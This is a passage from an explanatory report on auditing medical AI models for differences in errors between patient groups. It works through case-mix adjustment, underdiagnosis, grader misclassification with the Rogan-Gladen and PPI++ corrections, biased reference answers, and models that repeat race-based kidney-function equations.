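Now suppose the two groups are equally ill, each with 100 complicated patients per 1,000. The other 400 hard cases in group B are simple illnesses that doctors documented poorly, perhaps because nobody called an interpreter. With full notes, group B would have had 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and 30 errors instead of 70. The poor notes cause 40 of those 70 errors, but an auditor who standardises by difficulty would report no gap.

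Standardising by illness gives a different answer. The error rates stay at 3% in group A and 7% in group B, because the groups have the same mix of illnesses. Among patients with simple illnesses, the model errs on 2% in group A and on 58 of 900 (6.4%) in group B. Among those with complicated illnesses, it errs on 12% in both.

A causal diagram, which draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, makes the difference easier to see. This example has two paths from group to error:

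group → illness → error

group → notes → error

There may also be a direct arrow from group to error, if the model responds to the group itself. The first arrow in each path need not mean that belonging to a group causes illness or poor notes. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-headed arrow for unobserved causes that differ between groups, which could include poverty.

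Adjusting for a variable blocks the path that runs through it. As with the pauses in speech, the right adjustment depends on the question.

| Question | Adjust for |
|---|---|
| Does the model respond to the group itself? | Illness and notes |
| Do equally ill patients get equally accurate answers? | Illness only |
| Which group's patients experience more errors? | Nothing |

For all three questions, adjusting for a consequence of the error is a mistake. If a missed diagnosis keeps people in hospital longer, for example, matching patients by length of stay would compare some who stayed long because they were very ill with others who stayed long because the model missed their diagnosis.

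The second question is the hardest to answer from records, because auditors learn how ill a patient was mostly from the notes. Vital signs, blood tests and later events help, since they depend less on how much the doctor wrote. An experiment can also measure how missing notes affect errors, by deleting passages from complete records in both groups and counting the extra mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that language models coped better with missing data in triage than conventional machine learning did. That is encouraging, but language models could still do worse on thin notes than on full ones.

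### Missed disease in chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined how often image classifiers underdiagnosed patients, that is, labelled ill patients as healthy. They used three large sets of chest X-rays and one set drawn from several sources. The classifiers, which predate today's vision-language models, consistently underdiagnosed patients from groups that medicine has historically served badly, including women, Black patients and people on low incomes.

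This result is worrying, but a difference in underdiagnosis alone does not show that a model is biased. The difference also depends on how common the disease is in each group (the base rate) and on the level of risk at which the model reports disease (the threshold). Pfohl and colleagues argue that even the best possible model will usually have different error rates in different groups.

To see why, imagine a model that calculates every patient's risk exactly. Some patients have a risk of 60% and the others 10%, and the model flags anyone above 50%.

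| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 60%, flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Risk of 10%, not flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Ill | 350 | 200 |
| Ill but not flagged | 50 (14% of the ill) | 80 (40% of the ill) |
| Healthy but flagged | 200 (31% of the healthy) | 80 (10% of the healthy) |

The model misses 40% of the ill patients in group B and only 14% in group A, yet no model with the same information could estimate the risks better. The gap arises because more of the ill patients in group B look low-risk. The 80 missed patients go without a diagnosis, so a hospital has reason to act, but retraining the model on the same information would not help them. The hospital would need to lower the threshold, which would cause more false alarms, or add another test.

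Later models show a similar pattern. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that one model's underdiagnosis rate on a large set of chest X-rays differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The groups in which the model missed more disease had fewer false alarms.

A difference in base rates would produce that pattern, and it is a plausible explanation for the age gap, since heart and lung disease are far more common at 80 than at 30. But a model that systematically underestimated one group's risk would also miss more disease in that group and raise fewer false alarms. Checking calibration can distinguish the two explanations. In every group, about 60% of the patients to whom the model assigns a 60% risk should be ill. If 80% of them are ill in one group, the model is underestimating that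 group's risk, whatever the base rates. A third possibility, that the model is worse at distinguishing ill from healthy patients in one group's images, would usually produce more errors of both kinds for that group.

All of these checks assume that the recorded diagnoses are correct, which is a large assumption when the diagnoses themselves may be biased.

### When unequal rates point to a fault

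A model with equal error rates across groups can still give inaccurate risk estimates. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both group A and group B. A model that reports disease whenever it detects the shadow misses 20% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in each group. But if half of group A and a tenth of group B are ill, a patient with the shadow has an 89% chance of being ill in group A and a 47% chance in group B. A model without information about the group has to give both patients the same risk. If the groups are the same size, the best single estimate is 77%, which is too low for group A and much too high for group B.

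Pfohl and colleagues call this situation label shift, meaning that the disease produces the same findings in every group but is more common in some. Of their six scenarios, this is the only one where the rates of missed disease and false alarms should be equal across groups, and only if the model does not use group membership. They call the earlier example with exact risks covariate shift, because a given set of findings means the same risk in every group but some groups have more high-risk patients. Under presentation shift, the disease is equally common in every group but looks different, as when a heart attack causes different symptoms in women and men. In that case, neither the findings nor the true diagnosis explains the difference in error rates, and a model given the patient's sex should do better than one without it.

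Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to check whether a variable such as difficulty explains a gap. The auditor weights every patient in the population by the chance that a patient with the same value of that variable belongs to the group, then compares the weighted error rate with the group's actual one. In the case-mix example, the weights for group B are 500/1,400 = 0.36 for an easy case and 500/600 = 0.83 for a hard one. The weighted population has as many easy cases as hard ones and an error rate of 7%, the same as group B's, so difficulty explains the whole gap.

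The comparison can understate a problem in a large group, because the whole population includes that group. If the model erred on 16% of group B's hard cases and 12% of group A's, group B's actual error rate would be 9% and the weighted rate 8.7%, a difference of only 0.3 points. Standardising group A to group B's mix of cases would show a gap of 2 points.

If the model was not told the patient's group, and a gap between groups remains after the auditor has weighted by everything the model saw, then the same findings mean different risks in different groups. The model therefore lacks some relevant information. Adding group membership, or preferably the factors it stands in for, should improve the predictions.

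Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, with models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. For income, people's other characteristics explained much of the difference in model performance between racial and ethnic groups. For insurance, they generally did not, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group. The models made ordinary statistical predictions from tables, so the results show that the method works but not how often it would find a fault when applied to clinical notes.

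A model with a weighted difference of zero can still perform poorly. Suppose the existing model errs on 12% of hard cases and a better model would err on 4%. Switching would prevent 40 errors per 1,000 patients in group B and only 8 in group A. The existing model passes the weighted comparison because its error rate on equally hard cases is the same in both groups, but group B suffers most of the harm from its poor performance. This could easily happen if the developers trained the model on too few hard cases.

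The comparison is also unreliable when the inputs reveal the group almost perfectly, as scans can reveal race. Few patients in one group then have a close match in the other, and adjusting for the whole scan will seem to explain any gap. The full text of a note could cause the same problem, since its wording can reveal a patient's background. It is safer to adjust for a short list of clinical facts and to check that both groups include patients with each combination of those facts.

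Pfohl and colleagues analyse predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, and their argument applies better to a language model's diagnoses than to its hallucinations. Some patients' symptoms fit two diseases equally well, so even the best model will sometimes choose wrongly. But uncertainty never forces a model to invent a blood test result. A perfect model would have a hallucination rate of zero in every group, so if one group has a higher rate, at least some of its errors were avoidable. Case mix may still explain why that group had more of them.

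### Patients missing from the records

An auditor can only score patients whose records contain enough information to judge the model's answer. Suppose 100 patients in each group have a blood clot in the lung. The model recognises the 80 who have typical symptoms and misses the 20 who don't, so its true miss rate is 20% in both groups. The auditor includes only patients whose clot showed up on a scan. Doctors scanned everyone in group A, but in group B they scanned the 80 typical patients and only 5 of the others. The recorded miss rate is 20% in group A and 5/85, or 6%, in group B. The model seems to work better for group B because doctors also overlooked 15 of the clots it missed.

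Adjusting for case mix can't correct this, because the missing patients aren't in the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that selection does less damage when entry into the data depends only on a patient's group or only on facts that the model uses. In that case, the best predictor for each group also works for the patients left out. When entry depends on both the disease and the group, as with the scans, even a model that fits the records perfectly may not fit everyone else. The auditor can't detect this from the records alone and needs outside information, such as how often each group gets scanned or what later happened to patients who weren't scanned.

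Group labels can also be wrong. In the case-mix example, the error rates were 3% for group A and 7% for group B. If clerks entered the wrong group for a random 20% of patients in each, the patients labelled A would have an error rate of 3.8% and those labelled B 6.2%, so the gap would shrink from 4 points to 2.4. Random labelling mistakes make groups look more alike, and an audit may find no significant difference for that reason alone.

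Missing labels are less predictable, because they are rarely missing at random. Suppose half of the hard cases in each group have no recorded race because the patients were too ill to answer questions. If the auditor drops these 300 patients, the groups' error rates fall to 2.5% and 5.3%, and the results leave out the patients with the highest error rate, 12%. Reporting "unknown" as a separate group would at least show that something is wrong.

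### A triage audit tied to what happened to patients

An audit can control comparisons between real patients by editing their records and judging the model's answers against what happened to them. Jarrett and colleagues did this in the triage audit mentioned earlier, with emergency records from two American hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts and Stanford in California. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers matched patients who at first seemed about equally ill. They then asked three open models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should get priority. With no added information, all three models picked the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance.

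The researchers then added details to the records, such as a history of mental illness or substance use, and checked whether the models' choices changed. They counted a change as harmful if it lowered the priority of a patient who later became seriously ill. Some of the strongest effects came from describing a patient as a frequent visitor or mentioning past psychiatric emergencies. Young and Matthews also list age, homelessness and substance use as causes.

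As in other paired tests, case mix can't explain the changes. Another advantage is that nobody has to decide what the right triage level was. Because the models had to choose between two patients, the test also resembles a crowded emergency department more closely than one where they rate patients one at a time.

The role of stigma is less clear. One comparison used "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" as the neutral wording and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" as the stigmatising wording. These describe different medical situations, since someone who injected heroin that day may be at risk of an overdose or a serious infection. If anything, that risk should raise the patient's priority, so a model that lowers it is making a mistake whether or not stigma is the reason. Another comparison used "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" and "17 visits in the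 past 12 months", which also differ in more than tone.

More fundamentally, the researchers judge the model's response to an edited record by what happened to the patient in the original one. If they add a psychiatric history to the record of someone who never had one, nobody knows how a patient with that history would have fared. If such patients really do deteriorate less often than others with the same vital signs, a lower priority would be right on average, even though it was wrong for the person whose outcome the researchers used. This possibility seems unlikely to explain all of the harmful changes, but the effect would be more convincing if it also appeared among patients who really had the history.

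The audit found no harmful changes from race, language or insurance, which fits the pain audit's results on race. But it tested only three open models, and only information that the researchers added to the text, so subtler signals in real notes could still have effects. Neither UT Southwestern nor Young and Matthews report the audit's confidence intervals, so their accounts don't show how large an effect it could have missed.

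Outcomes can also depend on the care patients received. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews cite a study by Schrader and Lewis in which African American patients got less urgent triage scores and waited longer than white patients with matched cases. A patient who waits for hours may deteriorate when an equally ill patient seen at once would not. If triage differed by race in the same way at Stanford or Beth Israel, the outcomes Jarrett and colleagues used to identify the higher-risk patient partly reflect who had to wait.

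## How graders and reference answers can create or hide a group difference

Every error rate in an audit depends on a grader, the person, program or model that decides whether an output contains an error. Asgari and colleagues used clinicians, Wu and colleagues used a program, and Vohra used a language model to judge whether a reply admitted that the image was missing. All graders make mistakes, and if they make more for one group of patients than for another, an audit can report a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification.

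### A gap made by the grader

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real errors that it marks as errors. Its specificity is the share of error-free outputs that it passes. If p is the true error rate, then

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the real errors that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms.

Suppose a model errs in 10% of its outputs for both group A and group B. The grader catches 80% of the errors in each group, but it also wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs for group A and 10% for group B, perhaps because it mistakes unfamiliar phrases in group B's notes for things the model made up.

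| Per 1,000 outputs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 100 | 100 |
| Real errors that the grader catches | 80 | 80 |
| Error-free outputs that the grader marks as errors | 45 | 90 |
| Observed error rate | 12.5% | 17% |

The grader produced the whole 4.5-percentage-point gap. With about 1,000 outputs per group, an ordinary significance test would detect this false gap four times in five, and more often with a larger sample.

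A grader can also hide a real gap. Suppose the true error rate is 10% in group A and 15% in group B, and the grader wrongly marks 5% of correct answers as errors in both groups (a specificity of 0.95). If the grader catches 80% of group A's errors but only 55% of group B's, the observed error rate is 12.5% in both.

Grading mistakes that are equally common in both groups distort the comparison less. On average, they multiply the true gap by the grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, this factor is 0.75, so true error rates of 10% and 20% become 12.5% and 20%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. If the grader is better than chance, such mistakes make a real gap harder to detect but do not create or reverse one.

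### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Researchers usually defend an automated grader with a single accuracy figure for all outputs combined. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that such a figure does little to validate a comparison between groups. In the study, six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists under six kinds of prompt, and an automated pipeline marked unsupported claims. The study's groups are prompts rather than patients, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

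In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the pipeline had an F1 score of 0.916 (F1 combines missed errors and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts, but with so few responses per prompt, this spread was not statistically significant. The evidence from 300 matched cases is stronger. When the pipeline graded the responses, models made unsupported claims 9.3 percentage points more often after a message expressing confidence in their knowledge than after a neutral one. When another language model graded the same responses, the gap was 2.3 points and could have been zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both graders. The study shows that most of a gap can depend on the choice of grader, but it can't show which grader was right because no human graded the responses.

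*HealMed* (2026) is a medical example in which the grader's scores depended on language. Medical experts and a language model scored the same 45 answers in each of three languages on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Language | Experts | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 |
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 |

Experts scored the Thai answers 0.84 points lower than the Japanese ones, but the automated grader scored them only 0.08 points lower. An audit that relied on the grader would have missed nearly the whole difference. The grader scored Japanese answers especially low on whether they matched the reference answer, 1.04 points below the experts' scores. However, the 45 answers came from only 15 questions. Each language also needed experts who could read it, so the Japanese experts may simply have been more generous.

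### Correcting the rates

If an auditor knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity in each group, they can solve the formula for the true rate. The result is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models as graders:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

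For group A, this gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075/0.75 = 10%. For group B, it gives 0.07/0.70 = 10%, so the false gap disappears.

The correction has to use each group's own figures. If the auditor used the average specificity of 0.925 for both groups, the corrected rates would be 6.9% and 13.1%, and the false gap would grow from 4.5 to 6.2 points.

To estimate these figures, the auditor should draw a random validation sample for each group from everything the grader scored, and have a more reliable judge, usually a panel of physicians, decide which outputs contain errors. Each sample must include real errors, to estimate sensitivity, and error-free outputs, to estimate specificity. Reviewing only the flagged outputs would reveal false alarms but none of the errors the grader missed. A sample weighted towards difficult responses is also misleading. For Crayton's neutral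 prompt, the second grader confirmed 67% of the pipeline's flags in such a sample, but 96% in the balanced one.

When errors are rare, a mistake in estimating the grader's specificity changes the corrected error rate more than an equal mistake in estimating its sensitivity. A one-point mistake in the auditor's estimate of specificity for group A moves the corrected rate by 1.2 points, compared with only 0.13 for sensitivity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study outside medicine, had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, where three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the grader is then barely better than guessing.

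Precise correction therefore takes a lot of physicians' time. By the sample size formula given earlier, distinguishing a specificity of 0.95 from one of 0.90 requires about 430 error-free outputs per group, so physicians would have to review about 480 outputs per group. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected gap would extend about 5 points either side of zero, which is more than the false gap. Comparing the physicians' verdicts on the same outputs directly would give an interval of about 3.8 points either side, so in this case ignoring the grader gives a more precise estimate than correcting for its errors. Crayton's correction, based on 48 responses per prompt, gave an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. He recommends grading matched cases directly where that is feasible.

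There is a better way to combine the two sources:

estimate = physicians' rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate in all outputs − grader's rate in the sample)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes this method, PPI++. If the grader flags more errors in the full set than in the sample, the sample was probably easier than average, so the estimate goes up. The analyst chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example, applying PPI++ separately to each group, with a very large number of machine-graded outputs, would narrow the interval to about 3 points either side.

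### Opposite conclusions from the same answers

An auditor who lacks physicians' verdicts can at least check whether different graders agree. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this for mental health questions in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*. They generated 3.2 million prompts from invented patients, varying race, gender, medical history and writing style, and collected 29,256 answers from three models to some of those prompts.

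Three language models then graded the answers. They listed hallucinations and omissions, and recorded whether each answer advised managing at home, visiting a clinic, or having a test or referral. A fourth model ran a check in which several copies of it criticised each other's lists of errors.

Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For example, if one grader always answers no and another answers yes 2.4% of the time, they agree on 97.6% of answers. Chance alone would produce the same agreement, so kappa is 0. Two of the graders, Llama and OLMo, had almost this result for tests and referrals, with 97.6%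 agreement and a kappa of 0.000.

The graders' average kappa was 0.118 across the three kinds of advice, not counting hallucinations or omissions. Much of the low agreement seems to come from one poor grader, Llama, which marked nearly every answer as advising both home management and a visit. Kappa between the other two graders, OLMo and Qwen, was 0.48 for home management and 0.375 for tests and referrals, which is still low.

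Two graders, OLMo and Qwen, gave opposite results for the effect of writing style. Both graded the same Llama answers to questions in the style of someone with an eighth-grade education. OLMo marked a larger share of answers as advising a clinic visit when the questions lacked detail than when they were detailed, while Qwen marked a smaller share. Both differences were statistically significant. No grader found significant differences by race or gender in the three kinds of advice. For hallucinations and omissions, whether a difference was significant depended on which model answered and which model graded.

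The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The 48 writing styles in the dataset form 1,128 pairs. If style had no effect and two unrelated graders tested every pair at the 5% level, they would reach opposite significant results on about 1.4 pairs by chance (1,128 × 0.05 × 0.05/2). Liu and colleagues also removed answers that were too similar to others in the same comparison, which probably made the differences look larger than they would in ordinary use. The low agreement is harder to dismiss, but the three graders were small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

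### Newer graders

Newer graders do much better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as graders. In the ten studies it examined for agreement between the model and human experts, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. These figures may overstate typical agreement, since researchers have less reason to publish a low kappa for their own grader. Performance can also be fragile. In one study, the kappa for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the medical concepts it was checking.

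*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four recent AI graders, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on whether 200 answers responded safely when part of the patient's message was missing. Their agreement was 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. In a blinded sample of 50 answers, the AI graders approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The AI graders generally approved more answers than the clinicians did, but the two clinicians' approval rates were 18 percentage points apart, the same as the gap between the highest and lowest AI graders.

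Disagreement among human graders limits how well an automated grader can be expected to agree with them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the average kappa between physicians judging whether answers were correct was only 0.56 to 0.66, depending on which model had written the answers. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of language models agreed with expert panels better than a second human panel did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases.

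These figures don't measure whether mistakes fall equally on different groups of patients. Two graders can agree because they share a bias. For health chatbots in Indian languages, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.40 between two automated graders but only 0.13 between either of them and human raters. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), human raters detected a difference in empathy between answers to two demographic groups, but GPT and Claude did not.

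Comparing kappa between groups would not show whether a grader is equally accurate for both either, because kappa depends on how common each label is. In one part of *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), two graders each marked only one of 83 answers as correct, but not the same one. They agreed on the other 81, yet kappa was −0.012. If errors are much rarer in one group, kappa can be lower there even when the grader's accuracy is the same. The grader's sensitivity and specificity within each group are more informative.

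### When the reference answer is biased

A grader can apply the reference answer perfectly and still produce a false result if that answer is biased. Suppose 100 patients in each group needed a strong painkiller, but doctors gave it to only 80 in group A and 60 in group B, and the auditor treats the doctors' decisions as correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need the drug | 100 | 100 |
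| Patients whose doctors gave it | 80 | 60 |
| "Errors" by a model that copies the doctors | 0 | 0 |
| "Errors" by a model that treats everyone who needs it | 20 | 40 |

The model that repeats the undertreatment in the records gets a perfect score, while the model that recommends the correct treatment for everyone appears to err twice as often for group B as for group A. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't fix this if the validation sample relies on the same records.

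The classic case is the care-management algorithm mentioned earlier, which used predicted cost as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it gave Black patients systematically lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, as Bellibatlu and colleagues summarise.

An ordinary accuracy check can miss this. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but the health system spends $10,000 a year on one and $7,000 on the other, who has more trouble getting appointments. An algorithm that predicts both amounts exactly makes no errors when the auditor checks it against cost, yet it rates the second patient as 30% less needy. The auditor would need a more direct measure of illness to find the fault.

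*Q-Pain* (2021) is a smaller example. It acknowledges that pain care lacks universal standards but gives the low opioid dose as the reference answer to every main case. Young and Matthews compared the models' replies with this answer as a rough check of their plausibility. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning off, matched it in 85% of replies, while Llama 3.2 3B matched it in only 5%, mainly because it nearly always chose the high dose. Young and Matthews warn that agreement does not measure quality or safety, since some patients may need more than the low dose.

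A fixed reference dose could also cause undertreatment to be scored as correct. Suppose the reference answer is always the low dose, and a model offers that dose to 50% of men and 70% of women with the same pain, and the high dose to the rest. The model would score 50% for men and 70% for women, so women would appear to get better care even if many of them needed the high dose. The pain audit avoided this problem in its main analysis by comparing patients with each other instead of with the reference answer.

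### Reducing the risk

The simplest precaution is to hide the patient's group from the grader. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical student writing lower scores when the prompt mentioned a low-income background. Physicians who grade need blinding too. In a study by Hoffman and colleagues that Young and Matthews cite, half of the white medical students and residents held false beliefs about how Black and white people differ biologically, and these participants gave a Black patient lower pain ratings.

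Auditors can usually remove names and labels before grading, unless the patient's group is clinically relevant, but they can't hide the language of an answer. They can also test the grader by giving it the same output with different patient labels and counting how often its verdict changes. Physicians who check an automated grader should not see its verdicts first. In the study with the negative corrected rates, the labelling form showed the automated verdict, which could have drawn the human reviewers towards it.

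Using several graders helps if the auditor reports each grader's results. A group difference that appears with only one grader remains doubtful. Averaging the scores is less useful, because it doesn't remove a bias that the graders share. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five automated graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining graders improved agreement only slightly. The graders should also come from different developers than the model under test. Li and colleagues warn that a grader may overlook errors typical of its own model family. If both models have learned the same false belief about Black patients, for example, the grader will miss the resulting errors, and its sensitivity will be lower for that group.

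Physicians should review a random sample of outputs within each group, and in a paired test they should grade both versions of the same cases. The auditor also has to validate automated graders separately for each kind of error, because a grader that reliably finds invented symptoms may still miss omissions. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, kappa between automated graders and the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the grader and criterion.

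For diagnosis and triage, the patient's later outcome can replace the grader's opinion, as it did in the audit by Jarrett and colleagues. But outcomes are not always known, because some patients never get the scan that would confirm a diagnosis. For a clinical note, the recording of the visit is a better standard, because it shows whether the patient mentioned a symptom.

Many treatment decisions have no single correct answer. For these, Bellibatlu and colleagues propose that clinicians define a range of acceptable actions for each case in advance. Their software can count changes within that range separately from changes that involve a clinical error, although they have not yet published results from it. If two doses are acceptable for a patient in pain, a model that tends to give women the lower one would make no errors by this standard, but the audit would still record the difference.

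## Social bias, disease prevalence and thin data as rival explanations

A model may still make different errors for Black and white patients after an audit has ruled out noise, case mix and faulty grading. Social bias is one of at least five possible explanations, and several can be true at once.

A model's errors may differ between patient groups because it applies a stereotype or a debunked medical belief. It may reproduce unequal care, because medical text records what doctors did, even when they should have acted differently. It may use the true prevalence of a disease, which can differ between groups. Its training data may contain too few examples about a group. Its safety training may also have overcorrected for the human bias that its developers wanted to remove, so that it errs in the opposite direction.

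| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype or debunked belief | The same false idea recurs from run to run, including when someone asks about it directly | Correct answers to direct questions, and no effect on cases |
| Imitation of unequal care | Treatment differs in the same direction as in human care, even when the diagnosis is certain | Differences in the opposite direction |
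| True prevalence | Diagnoses shift towards diseases that are more common in the group, by about the right amount | A much larger shift, or unequal pain relief for the same broken leg |
| Thin data | More errors for the group, of many kinds, often changing between runs | One specific wrong answer that keeps returning |
| Overcorrection | Differences reverse the human pattern, mostly when the text names the group | The same differences in the model before safety training |

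### A debunked belief about kidneys

The clearest case of a debunked belief comes from estimates of kidney function. Laboratories use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. An equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. An estimate of 55, below the usual threshold of 60 for chronic kidney disease, became 64. Medical societies have since rejected the adjustment.

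Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions about race-based medical beliefs, five times each. All four models repeated debunked claims in some answers. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes defended adjusting kidney function estimates for race with false claims about Black people's muscle mass, and all four models described racial differences in skin thickness that do not exist. But GPT-4 correctly answered in every run that Black and white patients have the same pain threshold. The researchers chose questions likely to expose failures, so the study shows that the models can repeat these beliefs but does not measure how often this affected patients.

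Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the kidney effect in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They asked three models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 invented patients, then fitted the official equation's formula to the answers. At the same age, sex and creatinine level, estimates for Black patients were 15.3% higher from GPT-4, 22.7% higher from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8% higher from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

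GPT-4's multiplier of 1.153 is so close to 1.159 that the model had almost certainly learned the old equation. Han and colleagues suggest that Claude's larger figure may mean a stronger racial bias, but the figure could also come from the MDRD equation, which laboratories used before 2009 with a multiplier of 1.212. Disease prevalence can't explain either result, because the task was to interpret a blood test, not diagnose a disease. These models are now old, and Gemini's result shows that the error was avoidable even then.

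### How much prevalence can justify

Prevalence is a legitimate clinical fact, and a doctor who ignored it would make more mistakes. Bayes' rule shows how much weight it deserves:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs in people with the disease than in people without it.

One disease might affect 1 in 10,000 people in group A and 3 in 10,000 in group B, while another affects 2 in 10,000 in both. With no other information, the first disease should rank below the second for a patient in group A and above it for a patient in group B. The patient's group therefore justifies a different ranking but not a diagnosis, because 9,997 out of 10,000 people in group B do not have the first disease.

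| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Chance of the first disease, group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 75% |

If the evidence is equally informative in both groups, belonging to group B triples the odds in every row. A weak test result would change the odds about as much, and nearly all the confidence in the bottom row comes from the evidence. An auditor can use this to check a model. If the group changes the model's odds by a factor of 50 when the true prevalence ratio is 3, prevalence does not explain the difference.

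The missing-image experiment gave the models no image, so the likelihood ratio was 1. Vohra writes that bias and a calibrated prevalence prior are "observationally equivalent" explanations of which disease the models named, since melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. Vohra is right about the direction of the shift, but prevalence alone is a poor explanation for the diagnoses themselves, because ordinary moles are far more common than melanomas, even in older white men. A model that relied on prevalence would have answered "benign mole", yet Claude named melanoma in 94% of its replies about the 65-year-old white man.

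A model that always gives its top-ranked diagnosis will repeat it in every reply, even if that diagnosis ranks only slightly above the next one, so the 94% is not the probability that Claude assigned to melanoma. A small difference in ranking could produce the gap between 94% for the man and 5% for the woman. The ranking may also reflect what people write about, since few authors publish accounts of ordinary moles.

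A better test would be to ask the model for probabilities and then add real images, from blurred to clear. If the model uses prevalence properly, a clear photograph of an ordinary mole should outweigh the description of the patient.

### Models exaggerate real differences

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of American patients, covering 18 conditions, then compared the race and sex of these invented patients with published US disease statistics. The method comes from a study of GPT-4 by Zack and colleagues (2024).

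| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients, percentage points | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Conditions with a racial group over 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with the sexes over 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The newer reasoning models were no better than GPT-4 and overrepresented Black patients considerably more. However, the GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, not from a rerun with identical prompts.

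Some of the exaggeration may have a harmless cause. If 60% of patients with a disease are women, a model that always describes the more typical patient will describe only women, overstating their share by 40 percentage points even if it has learned the correct proportion. Docking and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it fits their finding that both models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever sex had the disease more often.

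Disease prevalence explains race less well. Suppose a disease is three times as common in Black Americans, who make up about 12% of the population, as in other Americans. Black people are then 0.36/(0.36 + 0.88) = 29% of the patients, so most patients are still not Black. A model that nearly always describes a Black patient has confused the chance that a Black person has the disease, which is relatively high, with the chance that a person with the disease is Black, which is under a third. This is a stereotype, even though it starts from a real difference in prevalence. When the researchers read a sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they found phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no figures.

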